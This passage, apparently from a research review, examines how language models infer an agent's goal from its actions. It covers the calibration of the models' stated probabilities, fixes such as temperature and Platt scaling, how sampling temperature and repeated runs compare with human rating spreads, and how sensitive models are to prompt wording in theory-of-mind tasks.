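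GPT-5.4 included the true goal less often with 30% of the actions than with 10%, but it also cut its average list from 4.6 goals to 2.0, and its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%. The landmark program reached 54.2% precision from the same actions, so GPT-5.4 was narrowing its list faster than it was identifying the true goal.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's flat accuracy that it relies on general knowledge of the puzzles and does not use new evidence. That is slightly too strong, since its precision doubled as more of the plan was shown. Some of the increase comes from the easy Campus puzzles, which make up under 4% of the set when 10% of the plan is shown and 9% when all of it is. Without them, precision still rises from 15% to 26%, although accuracy falls from 42% to 39%. GPT-4o's performance is poor even so. Given the full plan, it missed the goal in more than half of the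 puzzles, although a careful reader can usually find it by working through the actions one at a time.

Qwen 3.5's results are weak evidence about its goal inference, because many of its answers were empty or unusable. On Campus, its accuracy at the five levels was 80%, 0%, 7%, 100% and 0%, a pattern that is hard to explain by how it weighs evidence. In one case it produced around 12,000 tokens and then answered only, "You put x on table." In another, it refused to continue because the agent could not pick up block C while holding block E. The objection was reasonable, since the prompt did not mention that the list of actions could be incomplete.

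### Are the scores really probabilities?

A model can make its scores add up to 1 without estimating how likely each goal is. In one Blocks World puzzle, GPT-OSS counted how many of each goal's facts already held, then divided by the total number of matches across all the goals. The top-scoring goal, which was the true one, had 3 of the 35 matches and so received 0.086. In another puzzle, all four of the top-scoring goal's facts already held and it received 0.109, but it was not the true goal.

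Under this rule, the favourite gets a low score whenever the list is long, however strong the evidence. Suppose there are 20 candidates with four facts each, the true goal matches on all four, and each of the other 19 matches on one. The true goal scores 4 ÷ 23, or 0.17. GPT-OSS, the most accurate model in the study, included the true goal among its favourites in 99% of Blocks World puzzles when given the full plan. If it scored most of these puzzles this way, it was severely underconfident.

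GPT-4o made the opposite error. Given 70% of the actions in one puzzle, it wrote that block A must end up on block W, but gave a probability of 1.0 to a goal with block O on W. That goal was wrong and contradicted the explanation. In another puzzle, the agent had put O on R. GPT-4o wrote that this fitted some goals better than others, but gave all the goals the same score.

A model can also assign equal probabilities for reasons other than weak evidence. In one puzzle, missing actions made the sequence look impossible, and GPT-OSS gave each of the 21 goals a probability of 1/21 because it could not interpret the puzzle. In a similar puzzle, it disregarded the apparent impossibility and gave one goal the highest probability.

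GPT-4o's preference for the first goal on the list would also harm calibration. Suppose the evidence doesn't distinguish between 20 goals, but the model assigns the first one a probability of 0.15. If the list is in random order, the first goal is correct only 5% of the time. Researchers could measure this preference by repeating each puzzle with the list rotated and checking whether the extra probability moves with the goal or stays with the first position.

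Gusmão and colleagues describe all the models as overconfident when they have seen few actions. They based this on the models' explanations for Blocks World and did not compare the scores with outcomes. They also ran each puzzle once per model and collected no human ratings, so the experiment can't show how closely the models agree with people.

### How the same answers could test calibration

The answers contain what a proper test needs, because every candidate has a score and the true goal is known. Suppose a model solves 100 puzzles with five candidates each, which gives 500 probabilities. We sort them by size and count how many of the goals in each group were true. The numbers here are invented:

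| Stated probability | Number of goals | Average stated probability | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

This model is overconfident when it gives a goal its highest probabilities, and the goals it gives very low probabilities are true twice as often as those probabilities imply. The goal it rates most likely has a probability of about 0.85 in 60 puzzles and 0.50 in the other 40, and it is the true goal in 60 of the 100. Gusmão and colleagues' accuracy measure would show only that 60%, and the figure would be the same if the model gave its top goal a probability of 0.99 in every puzzle.

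The expected calibration error is 0.11 if we count only the favourites and 0.04 if we count all 500 probabilities, because the 300 unlikely goals have small gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, which lower the average. A paper needs to state which version it uses. It should also give a separate table for each share of actions shown, because a model could be overconfident when shown 10% of the actions and underconfident when shown all of them, and these errors would partly cancel in a pooled table.

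### Stated confidence on other questions

Researchers have studied models' confidence in their own answers much more than their goal probabilities. Across Michael and colleagues' tasks, 11 models gave the answer they rated most likely an average probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, and it arises whenever confidence changes less from task to task than accuracy does.

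Of their tasks, the lifespan task is the most like goal inference, because some uncertainty remains however well the model reasons. The model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. The correct probability comes from US life tables. For the narrowest range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%. Over the whole task, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

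Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three studies from the second half of 2026:

- **Spotting AI-generated portraits.** In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.
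- **Judging biological hypotheses.** Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found that its probabilities were too low.
- **Predicting its own success on open conjectures.** Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested the Ultra version on 100 problems in geometric analysis. It gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score, on the version that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.351. Stating 10.3% every time would have scored 0.09.

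So a good result on one task is weak evidence about another, and none of these tasks involves inferring a goal.

The share of a model's wrong answers that it gave with high confidence doesn't measure calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six labs stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model could do the same. If it states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and 900 are right, it was highly confident in all 100 of its errors. The paper's stronger evidence of miscalibration is that the models routinely stated a confidence of 90 to 100 and were right far less often than that.

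Reasoning models are not reliably calibrated either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. The models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence clustered on the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Training one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score lowered its calibration error but did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The reward can only affect numbers that the model writes during training, and the model almost never wrote low ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the same clustering after calibration training.

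More reasoning can still help. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 200 multiple-choice questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. High effort gave no further improvement, with a score of 0.121.

### Do models change their minds by the right amount?

Calibration at each stage also requires a model to respond correctly to each new piece of evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured this by showing models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asking after each how likely a hypothesis was. Their measure of the change is the weight of evidence:

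weight = ln(p_after ÷ (1 − p_after)) − ln(p_before ÷ (1 − p_before))

If we ignore gold, then silver and bronze each have a probability of 0.50 after Alice's first three steps. The fourth step multiplies the odds on bronze by 0.711 ÷ 0.25, or 2.84, which raises its probability to 0.74. A model that went from 0.50 to 0.95 would have multiplied the odds by 19. In log odds, the correct change is 0.35 times the model's.

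Igoe and colleagues estimated the same ratio by comparing the models' changes with how often the hypotheses were true. A ratio of 1 means the changes were the right size, and every model's ratio was below 1, meaning its changes were too large. For Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, the ratio was 0.13, so its changes were about eight times as large as they should have been. The changes were less excessive for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both tended to give higher probabilities to true hypotheses than to false ones, but their Brier scores were no better than always answering 50% would give.

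A model can overreact to each result and still give probabilities that are too low overall if it starts from a low enough prior. The researchers had made half of the hypotheses true. A low prior might suit ordinary research, where true and false hypotheses are not balanced in this way. Goal puzzles have the same problem, because their designers choose the true goals. Telling the models to assume a prior of 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

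*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they receive new evidence. This should help them infer goals, but a model that updates correctly from a wrong prior still gives wrong probabilities.

### An agent's goal and the model's own answer

When the candidate goals are listed, the probability given to the most likely goal is also the probability that naming it would be correct. The same scores therefore apply to both kinds of question, as do practical problems such as answers that cluster on a few numbers or avoid probabilities near the middle of the range.

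However, a mathematics problem has a definite answer, and a sufficiently capable model can be sure of it. After Alice's third step, even a highly capable model has no justification for giving bronze more than 50% with equal priors. A model could understand every step correctly and still give 95% if it reports its confidence in its own reading of the scene. Greater ability should therefore reduce overconfidence on mathematics without necessarily reducing it on ambiguous scenes. Biology and lifespans are better guides than trivia or mathematics for this reason.

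It also matters whether a model states its probability before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards concerns a particular answer. A goal probability means the same thing in both cases, since it is about Alice's goal. But a probability written first, as in the planning puzzles, can't benefit from any comparison of the goals that the model writes later.

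### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a model is consistently overconfident, we can adjust its probabilities using scenes with known goals. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T:

new P(goal) = P(goal)^(1/T) ÷ the sum of P^(1/T) over all goals

This T is separate from the sampling temperature, and researchers fit it after the model has answered. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. In the invented puzzles, if the other four goals share the remaining probability equally, T = 1.4 reduces a favourite's probability from 0.85 to 0.70, which matches how often those favourites were right. It reduces a favourite at 0.50 to between about 0.42 and 0.45, depending on the other goals' probabilities.

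Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, warn against putting written probabilities directly into the usual formula, which is designed for a network's raw scores. Doing so pushes the probabilities closer together. With five goals and T = 1, even a goal stated at 100% comes out at 0.40. Taking logarithms of the probabilities first avoids this and is equivalent to the formula above.

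One of their tests is fairly close to goal inference. The models read a request to a voice assistant, such as "lower all volume on speakers please", and divided the probability among 60 things the user might want. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 14.5% to 7.2% for Claude 2, from 11.1% to 7.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 15.3% to 10.0% for Mixtral. These models are old, but the results show that the fitted temperature, T, can differ greatly between tasks. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it was 1.67 for the voice requests and 0.64 for judging whether film reviews were positive. Using either task's T on the other would have made calibration worse, so a T fitted on trivia questions should not be used on mazes.

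Temperature scaling also can't change which goal gets the highest probability. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates this limit with questions about cause and effect. A distribution of 1 for one goal and 0 for the rest stays the same at any T, so scaling wouldn't reduce GPT-4o's certainty about the wrong tower unless we first replaced the zeros with small positive numbers.

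For a single yes-or-no probability, Platt scaling adds a second number that can move all the probabilities up or down:

new p = σ(a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) turns the result back into a probability. The extra number can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Llama model had a calibration error of 0.568 on a set of trivia questions, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. Temperature scaling probably did worse because it cannot pull a high yes-or-no probability below 0.5, and the model was right much less than half the time. The 0.008 does not show that the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, because Platt scaling can leave the answers in their original order of confidence, as it did in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified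 Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). If we apply the method to each goal separately, we have to renormalise the results.

Training can improve the ranking as well. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on their biological hypotheses with proper scoring rules, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. When they left one area of biology out of training, the calibration carried over to it but the improved ranking did not. The calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in every area were true.

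### Matching people without being calibrated

Human ratings can't replace true goals in any of these corrections, because people's probabilities may be miscalibrated. Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, had people predict which of two responses a peer would give in various situations, and state how likely each prediction was to be right. *From The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence in this and related work at roughly 10 to 15 percent. People may be better at inferring a goal from someone's movements than at predicting a response, but there is no reason to assume that their goal ratings are calibrated.

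On the confidence items in *CogBattery* (2026), the models were more overconfident than people. People were right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 79%, while the 54 models averaged 66% accuracy and 86% confidence.

A calibrated model can also disagree with people. Suppose the favourite goal is true in 90% of clear scenes and 50% of ambiguous ones, and there are equally many of each. People who give it a probability of 0.9 in clear scenes and 0.5 in ambiguous ones are calibrated. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of scene and always assigns it 0.7 is also calibrated, because the favourite is true in 70% of scenes overall, but its probabilities don't vary with the human ones.

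*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses human crowd forecasts as a stand-in for the correct level of uncertainty. It argues that crowds revise their forecasts in the right direction even when the exact probabilities are off. A similar comparison for goals could test whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's as more actions appear, but not whether either set of ratings is calibrated.

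Correcting a model's calibration can reduce its agreement with people. Suppose people and a model both give the favourite goal a probability of 0.85 and split the rest equally among four other goals, and the favourite is the true goal 70% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 1.4 brings the model's calibration error close to zero, but increases the total variation distance between its probabilities and the human ones from 0 to 0.15.

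## What does sampling temperature change, and can repeated samples stand in for many people?

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's probabilities after it has stated them. Sampling temperature acts earlier, every time the model picks a token. The model produces a raw score, z, for each possible next token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens

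Here T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary token probabilities. Using any other value is equivalent to raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalising them. Temperatures below 1 increase the probability of the most likely token, while temperatures above 1 shift probability towards less likely tokens.

Suppose a model rates how likely it is that Alice wants the bronze trophy by answering with a single digit on the seven-point scale. At temperature T = 1, it answers 6 with probability 0.90, 5 with probability 0.08 and 4 with probability 0.02.

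| Temperature | P(6) | P(5) | P(4) | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 5.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 5.59 | 0.67 |

With the same scene and prompt, the mean rating falls at high temperatures because the alternatives to 6 are all lower. If 5 and 7 were equally likely alternatives, the mean would stay at 6. Papers therefore need to state the temperature even if they report only averages.

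This calculation works only if the model writes the rating first. If the model reasons before rating, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and an unusual word early on can change the conclusion, so no simple formula predicts the ratings at another temperature.

### What the spread of answers means

If a model writes that bronze has a probability of 80%, that number means the same thing at any temperature. A higher temperature only makes it more likely that the next run will produce 70% or 90% instead.

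Temperature changes the result when researchers count how often the model names each trophy. If bronze gets 74% of the answers at T = 1 and silver the rest, bronze gets 89% at T = 0.5 and 63% at T = 2.

A model's stated probability, the spread across its samples and the spread across people are separate quantities. Suppose 30 runs of a model all give a 75% probability that Alice's goal is bronze. That probability leaves doubt about her goal, but the answers don't vary between runs. Thirty people might also average 75%, with individual answers between 50% and 95%, because they read the scene or use the scale differently.

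People also vary when they answer the same question twice. Suppose each person's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points, and people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 12. Single ratings from many people then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 12²), or 14.4. A model whose runs have a standard deviation of 8 would vary as much as one person, but far less than the group. If each participant rates each scene only once, researchers can't separate the variation within each person from the variation between people.

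### Thirty runs against thirty people

Kamath and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, though they tested judgements of the likelihood of events, not of goals. They took 105 questions from an existing test of common sense, each with a situation and two possible effects, and split them into 210 items, one for each effect. For a drought, one item was about how likely it is that the crops perished, and the other was about how likely it is that the water became contaminated. The 328 participants gave each item 25 to 30 ratings in total. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each rated every item 30 times at their default temperatures.

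The models' ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with few in the middle. Human ratings peaked near the bottom, middle and top, with many in between. GPT-5 gave the least extreme ratings, but it also rarely chose the exact middle. The models' median ratings were similar to people's for effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but not for those in between. By contrast, a new group of people reproduced the original human medians across the whole scale.

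The models' ratings also varied much less from run to run than people's did from person to person. Kamath and colleagues measured this with differential entropy:

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Here f is the density of the ratings, and the differential entropy h is higher when the ratings cover more of the scale. If half the ratings were near 0 and half near 100, variance would be very high, but differential entropy would stay lower because the ratings form two tight clusters. Gemini 3's ratings had lower entropy than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's.

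The Wasserstein distance between each model's ratings and people's was far larger than the distance between two groups of people. The models' lack of variation alone accounts for some of this gap. If human ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, a model that always gives the human median is still at a distance of 12 points. For goal probabilities, the models' tendency to avoid the middle of the scale is the more serious problem, because it affects the typical rating as well as the spread.

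The models' written reasoning showed more uncertainty than their ratings did. In 90 of the 100 reasoning texts that Kamath and colleagues read, the model considered alternative outcomes. For a bike with a flat tyre, Kimi-K2 wrote that pumping it up was the most common response, but that the owner might replace the tube or go to a shop. Gemini 3 also reasoned for longer about items on which people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This correlation was weaker for the other models, and only 0.14 for GLM-4.6.

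Goal inference also has cases where the correct probability is near the middle. After Alice's third step, for example, silver and bronze are each 50% likely if the priors are equal. If models avoid middling probabilities here too, they will be least human-like in ambiguous scenes. The problem may be smaller when a model has to divide 100% among several goals, a task this study did not include.

### Does a higher temperature help?

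Kamath and colleagues repeated the test on 30 items at other temperatures. Higher temperatures made the ratings more varied and, for some models, brought them closer to the human distribution. But many runs turned into random text that continued to the 4,224-token limit without giving a rating. No model reached human-level variation before this happened.

Temperature hardly changes some models' answers. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading one sentence. "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is good at baking, and "even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he isn't. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. For the sentences with "only", all 2,400 of the model's answers were 5, while people averaged 4.31.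 The model's answers remained highly stable when the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences.

The softmax formula explains how this can happen. Suppose the rating 5 has a probability of 0.9999 at T = 1 and one other rating has the remaining 0.0001. At T = 2, the probability of 5 is still 0.99, and 20 answers in a row have an 82% chance of being identical.

A higher temperature also doesn't correct a judgement that is off on average. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. The task closest to goal inference has two scenarios. In one, an administrator notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, and is refused a promotion the next day. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the coworker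 had something to do with the refusal.

Across the two scenarios, people averaged 4.34 and nine models averaged 5.37, with 100 samples per model at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, which is further from neutral than people's average. Its answers also varied less. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, compared with about 1 for people.

Mai and colleagues then tried temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 on seven models, and five gave higher ratings than people did at every temperature. In another task, participants chose a teammate from one of two animal communities. Both communities had the same proportion of good behaviour, but there were twice as many statements about one of them. People chose the less-described community 46% of the time, and all seven models chose it less often at every temperature.

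Results from other tasks are mixed. In an operations-management experiment covered by *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models' answers clustered on a few options while people's covered a wide range. Raising the temperature spread out the models' answers and brought them closer to people's, although the comparison left out unusable answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) examined correlations between answers to different questionnaires. As the temperature rose above the default, these correlations moved further from the human ones in all three models.

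*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) helps explain the difference, using a task in which people and models respond to a word with an associated word. At higher temperatures, the models' answers became more varied but less typical of people's, and they never became as varied as those of 100 people. A higher temperature can fill gaps in a distribution, but with the model's less likely answers, which may not be the ones people would give.

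### Temperature 0, and temperatures that nobody can set

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token each time. This makes results easier to repeat, but it gives the most likely rating instead of the average one. Suppose a model's rating is 7 with a probability of 0.40, 3 with 0.35 and 2 with 0.25. At temperature 0 it always answers 7, although its average rating at temperature 1 is 4.35. Identical answers at temperature 0 therefore don't show that a model is confident. Runs can still differ at this setting, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) attributes to the provider's servers or to changes in the model behind them.

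Many recent models don't let users choose the temperature:

- **GPT-5:** a user who requests a temperature of 0.2 gets an error message that only the default of 1 is allowed, according to *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.
- **Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash:** these models ignore any temperature that the user sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.
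- **Claude Opus 4.7:** this model ignores the setting too, according to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models.

Gemini 3.7 Flash silently ignores the temperature setting. A program that requests temperature 0 will run normally, and the resulting paper may report a temperature that the model never used. An error message is better for research because it alerts the researcher to the problem. Even where the setting works, lowering it can have side effects. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

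Instead, users can often control how much a model reasons. In the follow-up by Kamath and colleagues, raising reasoning effort from low to high didn't significantly change the median rating for any of the 30 items in any model. Researchers should still report the setting, because defaults change. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the model's default effort as medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 used high.

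A model may also skip reasoning. When Kamath and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6, it typically gave the same rating all 30 times. At low and medium effort its output was always 10 tokens long, so it probably answered without reasoning. They left these results out of their main analysis because they couldn't tell what had happened.

### How many samples are enough?

A few samples usually give a fairly precise estimate of an average rating. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. With the standard deviation of 0.38 from the earlier table, it is 0.12 for 10 answers and 0.07 for 30.

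Noise in single answers also lowers a model's correlation with people. Suppose a model's average ratings vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and its single answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the averages correlate with human ratings at 0.80, single answers would correlate with them at about 0.67.

| Answers averaged per scene | Expected correlation with people |
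|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.79 |

Comparing one model's single answers with another's averages would therefore be unfair. Using three answers per scene, as in the LIRAS comparison, removes most of the loss in this example, but not all of it.

More samples don't help once the average is stable. In Wu and colleagues' text experiments, Gemma 4 26B's R² with human averages was 0.49 with 5 runs and 0.48 with 50. Sometimes one answer is enough. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used a single answer from each simulated survey respondent, and a separate test with 20 repeats for 30 of the respondents supported this choice.

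Estimating the spread takes more samples than estimating the average. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with 10 samples and 13% with 30.

Extra runs can't make up for a small number of scenes. Thirty runs on each of 16 animations give 480 answers, but they still cover only 16 situations. Statistical tests also shouldn't treat runs as participants, because researchers can keep adding runs to shrink the standard error until almost any difference from people becomes significant.

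Averaging can hide disagreement between runs, just as it can between people. In one experiment used by Wu and colleagues, pirates walk straight to where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, giving this an average rating of 82 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 80 to 85 in runs where it made the same inference and 20 to 30 in the others, so its average falls between the two ranges, at a rating that no run gave.

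### Personas and mixtures of models

If repeated runs vary too little, researchers can try changing the prompt each time, for example by adding a persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. Kamath and colleagues gave their models a different persona for each of the 30 runs, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa or someone imaginative but prone to self-doubt. This sometimes made the ratings slightly more varied, but never as varied as people's.

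Mai and colleagues asked models to act as decision makers of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and education levels. In the suspicious-coincidence task, every persona's mean rating was higher than the human mean, by more than 16% on average. Mixing these personas would give more varied answers, but the overall mean would still be too high.

A model's answers can become more varied without the model simulating different people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased the variety of models' answers more than personas or temperature did. That text doesn't describe anybody, so the variety it produces can't reflect differences between people. No model in the study was as varied as people, and models trained on human or AI preferences were less varied than versions without that training.

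Asking each persona the same question several times helps to separate the persona's effect from random variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* uses 1,000 personas, 15 questions and three repeats, which gives 45,000 answers from GPT-5-mini. If single answers from different personas have a variance of 6, and repeated answers from the same persona have a variance of 2, differences between personas account for the remaining 4. With only one answer per persona, the full variance of 6 could be mistaken for differences between people.

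Answers can also be pooled from several models. When Kamath and colleagues combined their eight models, the result was closer to the human distribution than the individual models were, but not as close as a second group of people. Pooling works best when models make different mistakes, but their mistakes are often similar. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. In the gameshow study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured silver after Alice had walked past it, so no mixture of the two would have favoured bronze.

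Wu and colleagues got better results by asking each model to write out the distribution of people's answers than by collecting repeated answers from it. At a temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as human answers, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with ten repeated answers and 0.11 with a written distribution. Ten answers give only a coarse picture of any distribution, which probably explains part of the difference.

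A written distribution is a prediction about other people, though. A model could correctly predict that observers will disagree about Alice and still give bronze 95% when asked for its own judgement.

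## How much does the wording of the prompt change the inferred goal?

Some changes to a prompt should alter the inferred goal, and others should not. A new rule or an extra observed action is a relevant change, because it adds evidence or alters what the existing evidence means. A synonym or a reordered list is an irrelevant change. For Alice and the trophies, the two kinds might look like this:

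| Change to the prompt | Kind | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes a fourth step south, past the silver trophy | Relevant | Bronze rises from 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Keys now open only doors of a different colour | Relevant | A yellow key becomes evidence against trophies behind a yellow door |
| "Walks" becomes "moves" | Irrelevant | Nothing |
| The list of trophies runs in a different order | Irrelevant | Nothing |
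| Alice becomes Priya | Irrelevant | Nothing |

Some edits are hard to classify as either rewordings or changes in meaning. Replacing "trying to reach" with "will pick up" can change the answer when Alice passes one trophy on the way to another. Swapping the names "gold" and "bronze" may also change it, because readers may expect contestants to prefer gold. Researchers can settle such cases by giving both versions to people and checking whether their ratings change.

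A good model's goal probabilities change when the prompt changes in a relevant way and stay stable otherwise. A model that always gives each trophy a probability of one third is stable but useless, because it ignores relevant changes too. A model that answers at random will change its answers as much for a new synonym as for a new rule.

An average score can hide a model's failure to respond to changes in a story. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested models on stories in which a character either knows where an object is or has a false belief about it. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. With high effort, it scored 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64.0% both times, but at high effort the model mostly answered as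 if the character's belief were false in both kinds of story.

Measuring how much a model responds both to changes in meaning and to rewording avoids this problem. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) did this for loan decisions and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model responded strongly to differences between applicants, but also noticeably to rewordings of the same application. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the sizes of the two effects when testing whether models abandon correct answers under pressure from the user. The spread between different kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. A goal-inference study could report the same ratio, comparing the spread between different rules with the spread between wordings of the same rule.

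### Stories with one fact changed

The best-known test of relevant changes is Ullman (2023), *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. It started with a task that GPT-3.5 had already passed, a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam had no reason to trust the label.

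| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | Chocolate |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | Popcorn |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | Not chocolate |
| A friend whom Sam believes told her it was popcorn | 97% | Popcorn |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | Popcorn |

An extra space in the prompt also changed which food GPT-3.5 favoured. For the transparent bag, Ullman tried a second ending, "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", which is closer to goal inference because the model has to fill in what Sam wants. The model favoured popcorn over chocolate, 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the prompt had an accidental double space before one sentence, and with it the model favoured chocolate, at 53%.

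Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply. The failures are a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 was reasoning about Sam's beliefs, but they don't show which step went wrong. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) looked for that step by making small changes to the transparent-bag story, and concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to the review by Keller and Eisenmann, stating this inference explicitly removes many of the errors, so part of the problem was a gap in knowledge about bags rather than about minds. Explicit statements don't always help, though. GPT-4 misjudged the yellow key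 in the gameshow study even though its prompt stated the rule.

Newer models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's, since models could have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini on 14 stories and scored both the answer and the reasoning. Claude got full marks on ten, but averaged 0.70 out of 1 on the same ten with its reasoning switched off. This suggests reasoning makes a model more responsive to relevant changes.

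In two of the other four stories, the containers are transparent, and in the remaining two, the object is on top of a container instead of inside it. Only GPT-5 got any credit on these four, earning half marks on the stories with transparent containers. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he could see the flower as soon as he came back. De Haan and colleagues scored only models on these stories, so we don't know how many people would make the same mistake.

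### Changing only the wording

Most recent tests of irrelevant changes to the prompt use tasks other than goal inference. In *JudgeSense* (2026), language models judged the quality of texts. On all four tasks, the models agreed with their own earlier answers less when the instructions were reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 0.18 for judgements of coherence and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other three tasks. The comparison with repeats matters because a model with very noisy answers disagrees with itself even when the prompt stays the same, which can hide the effect of wording.

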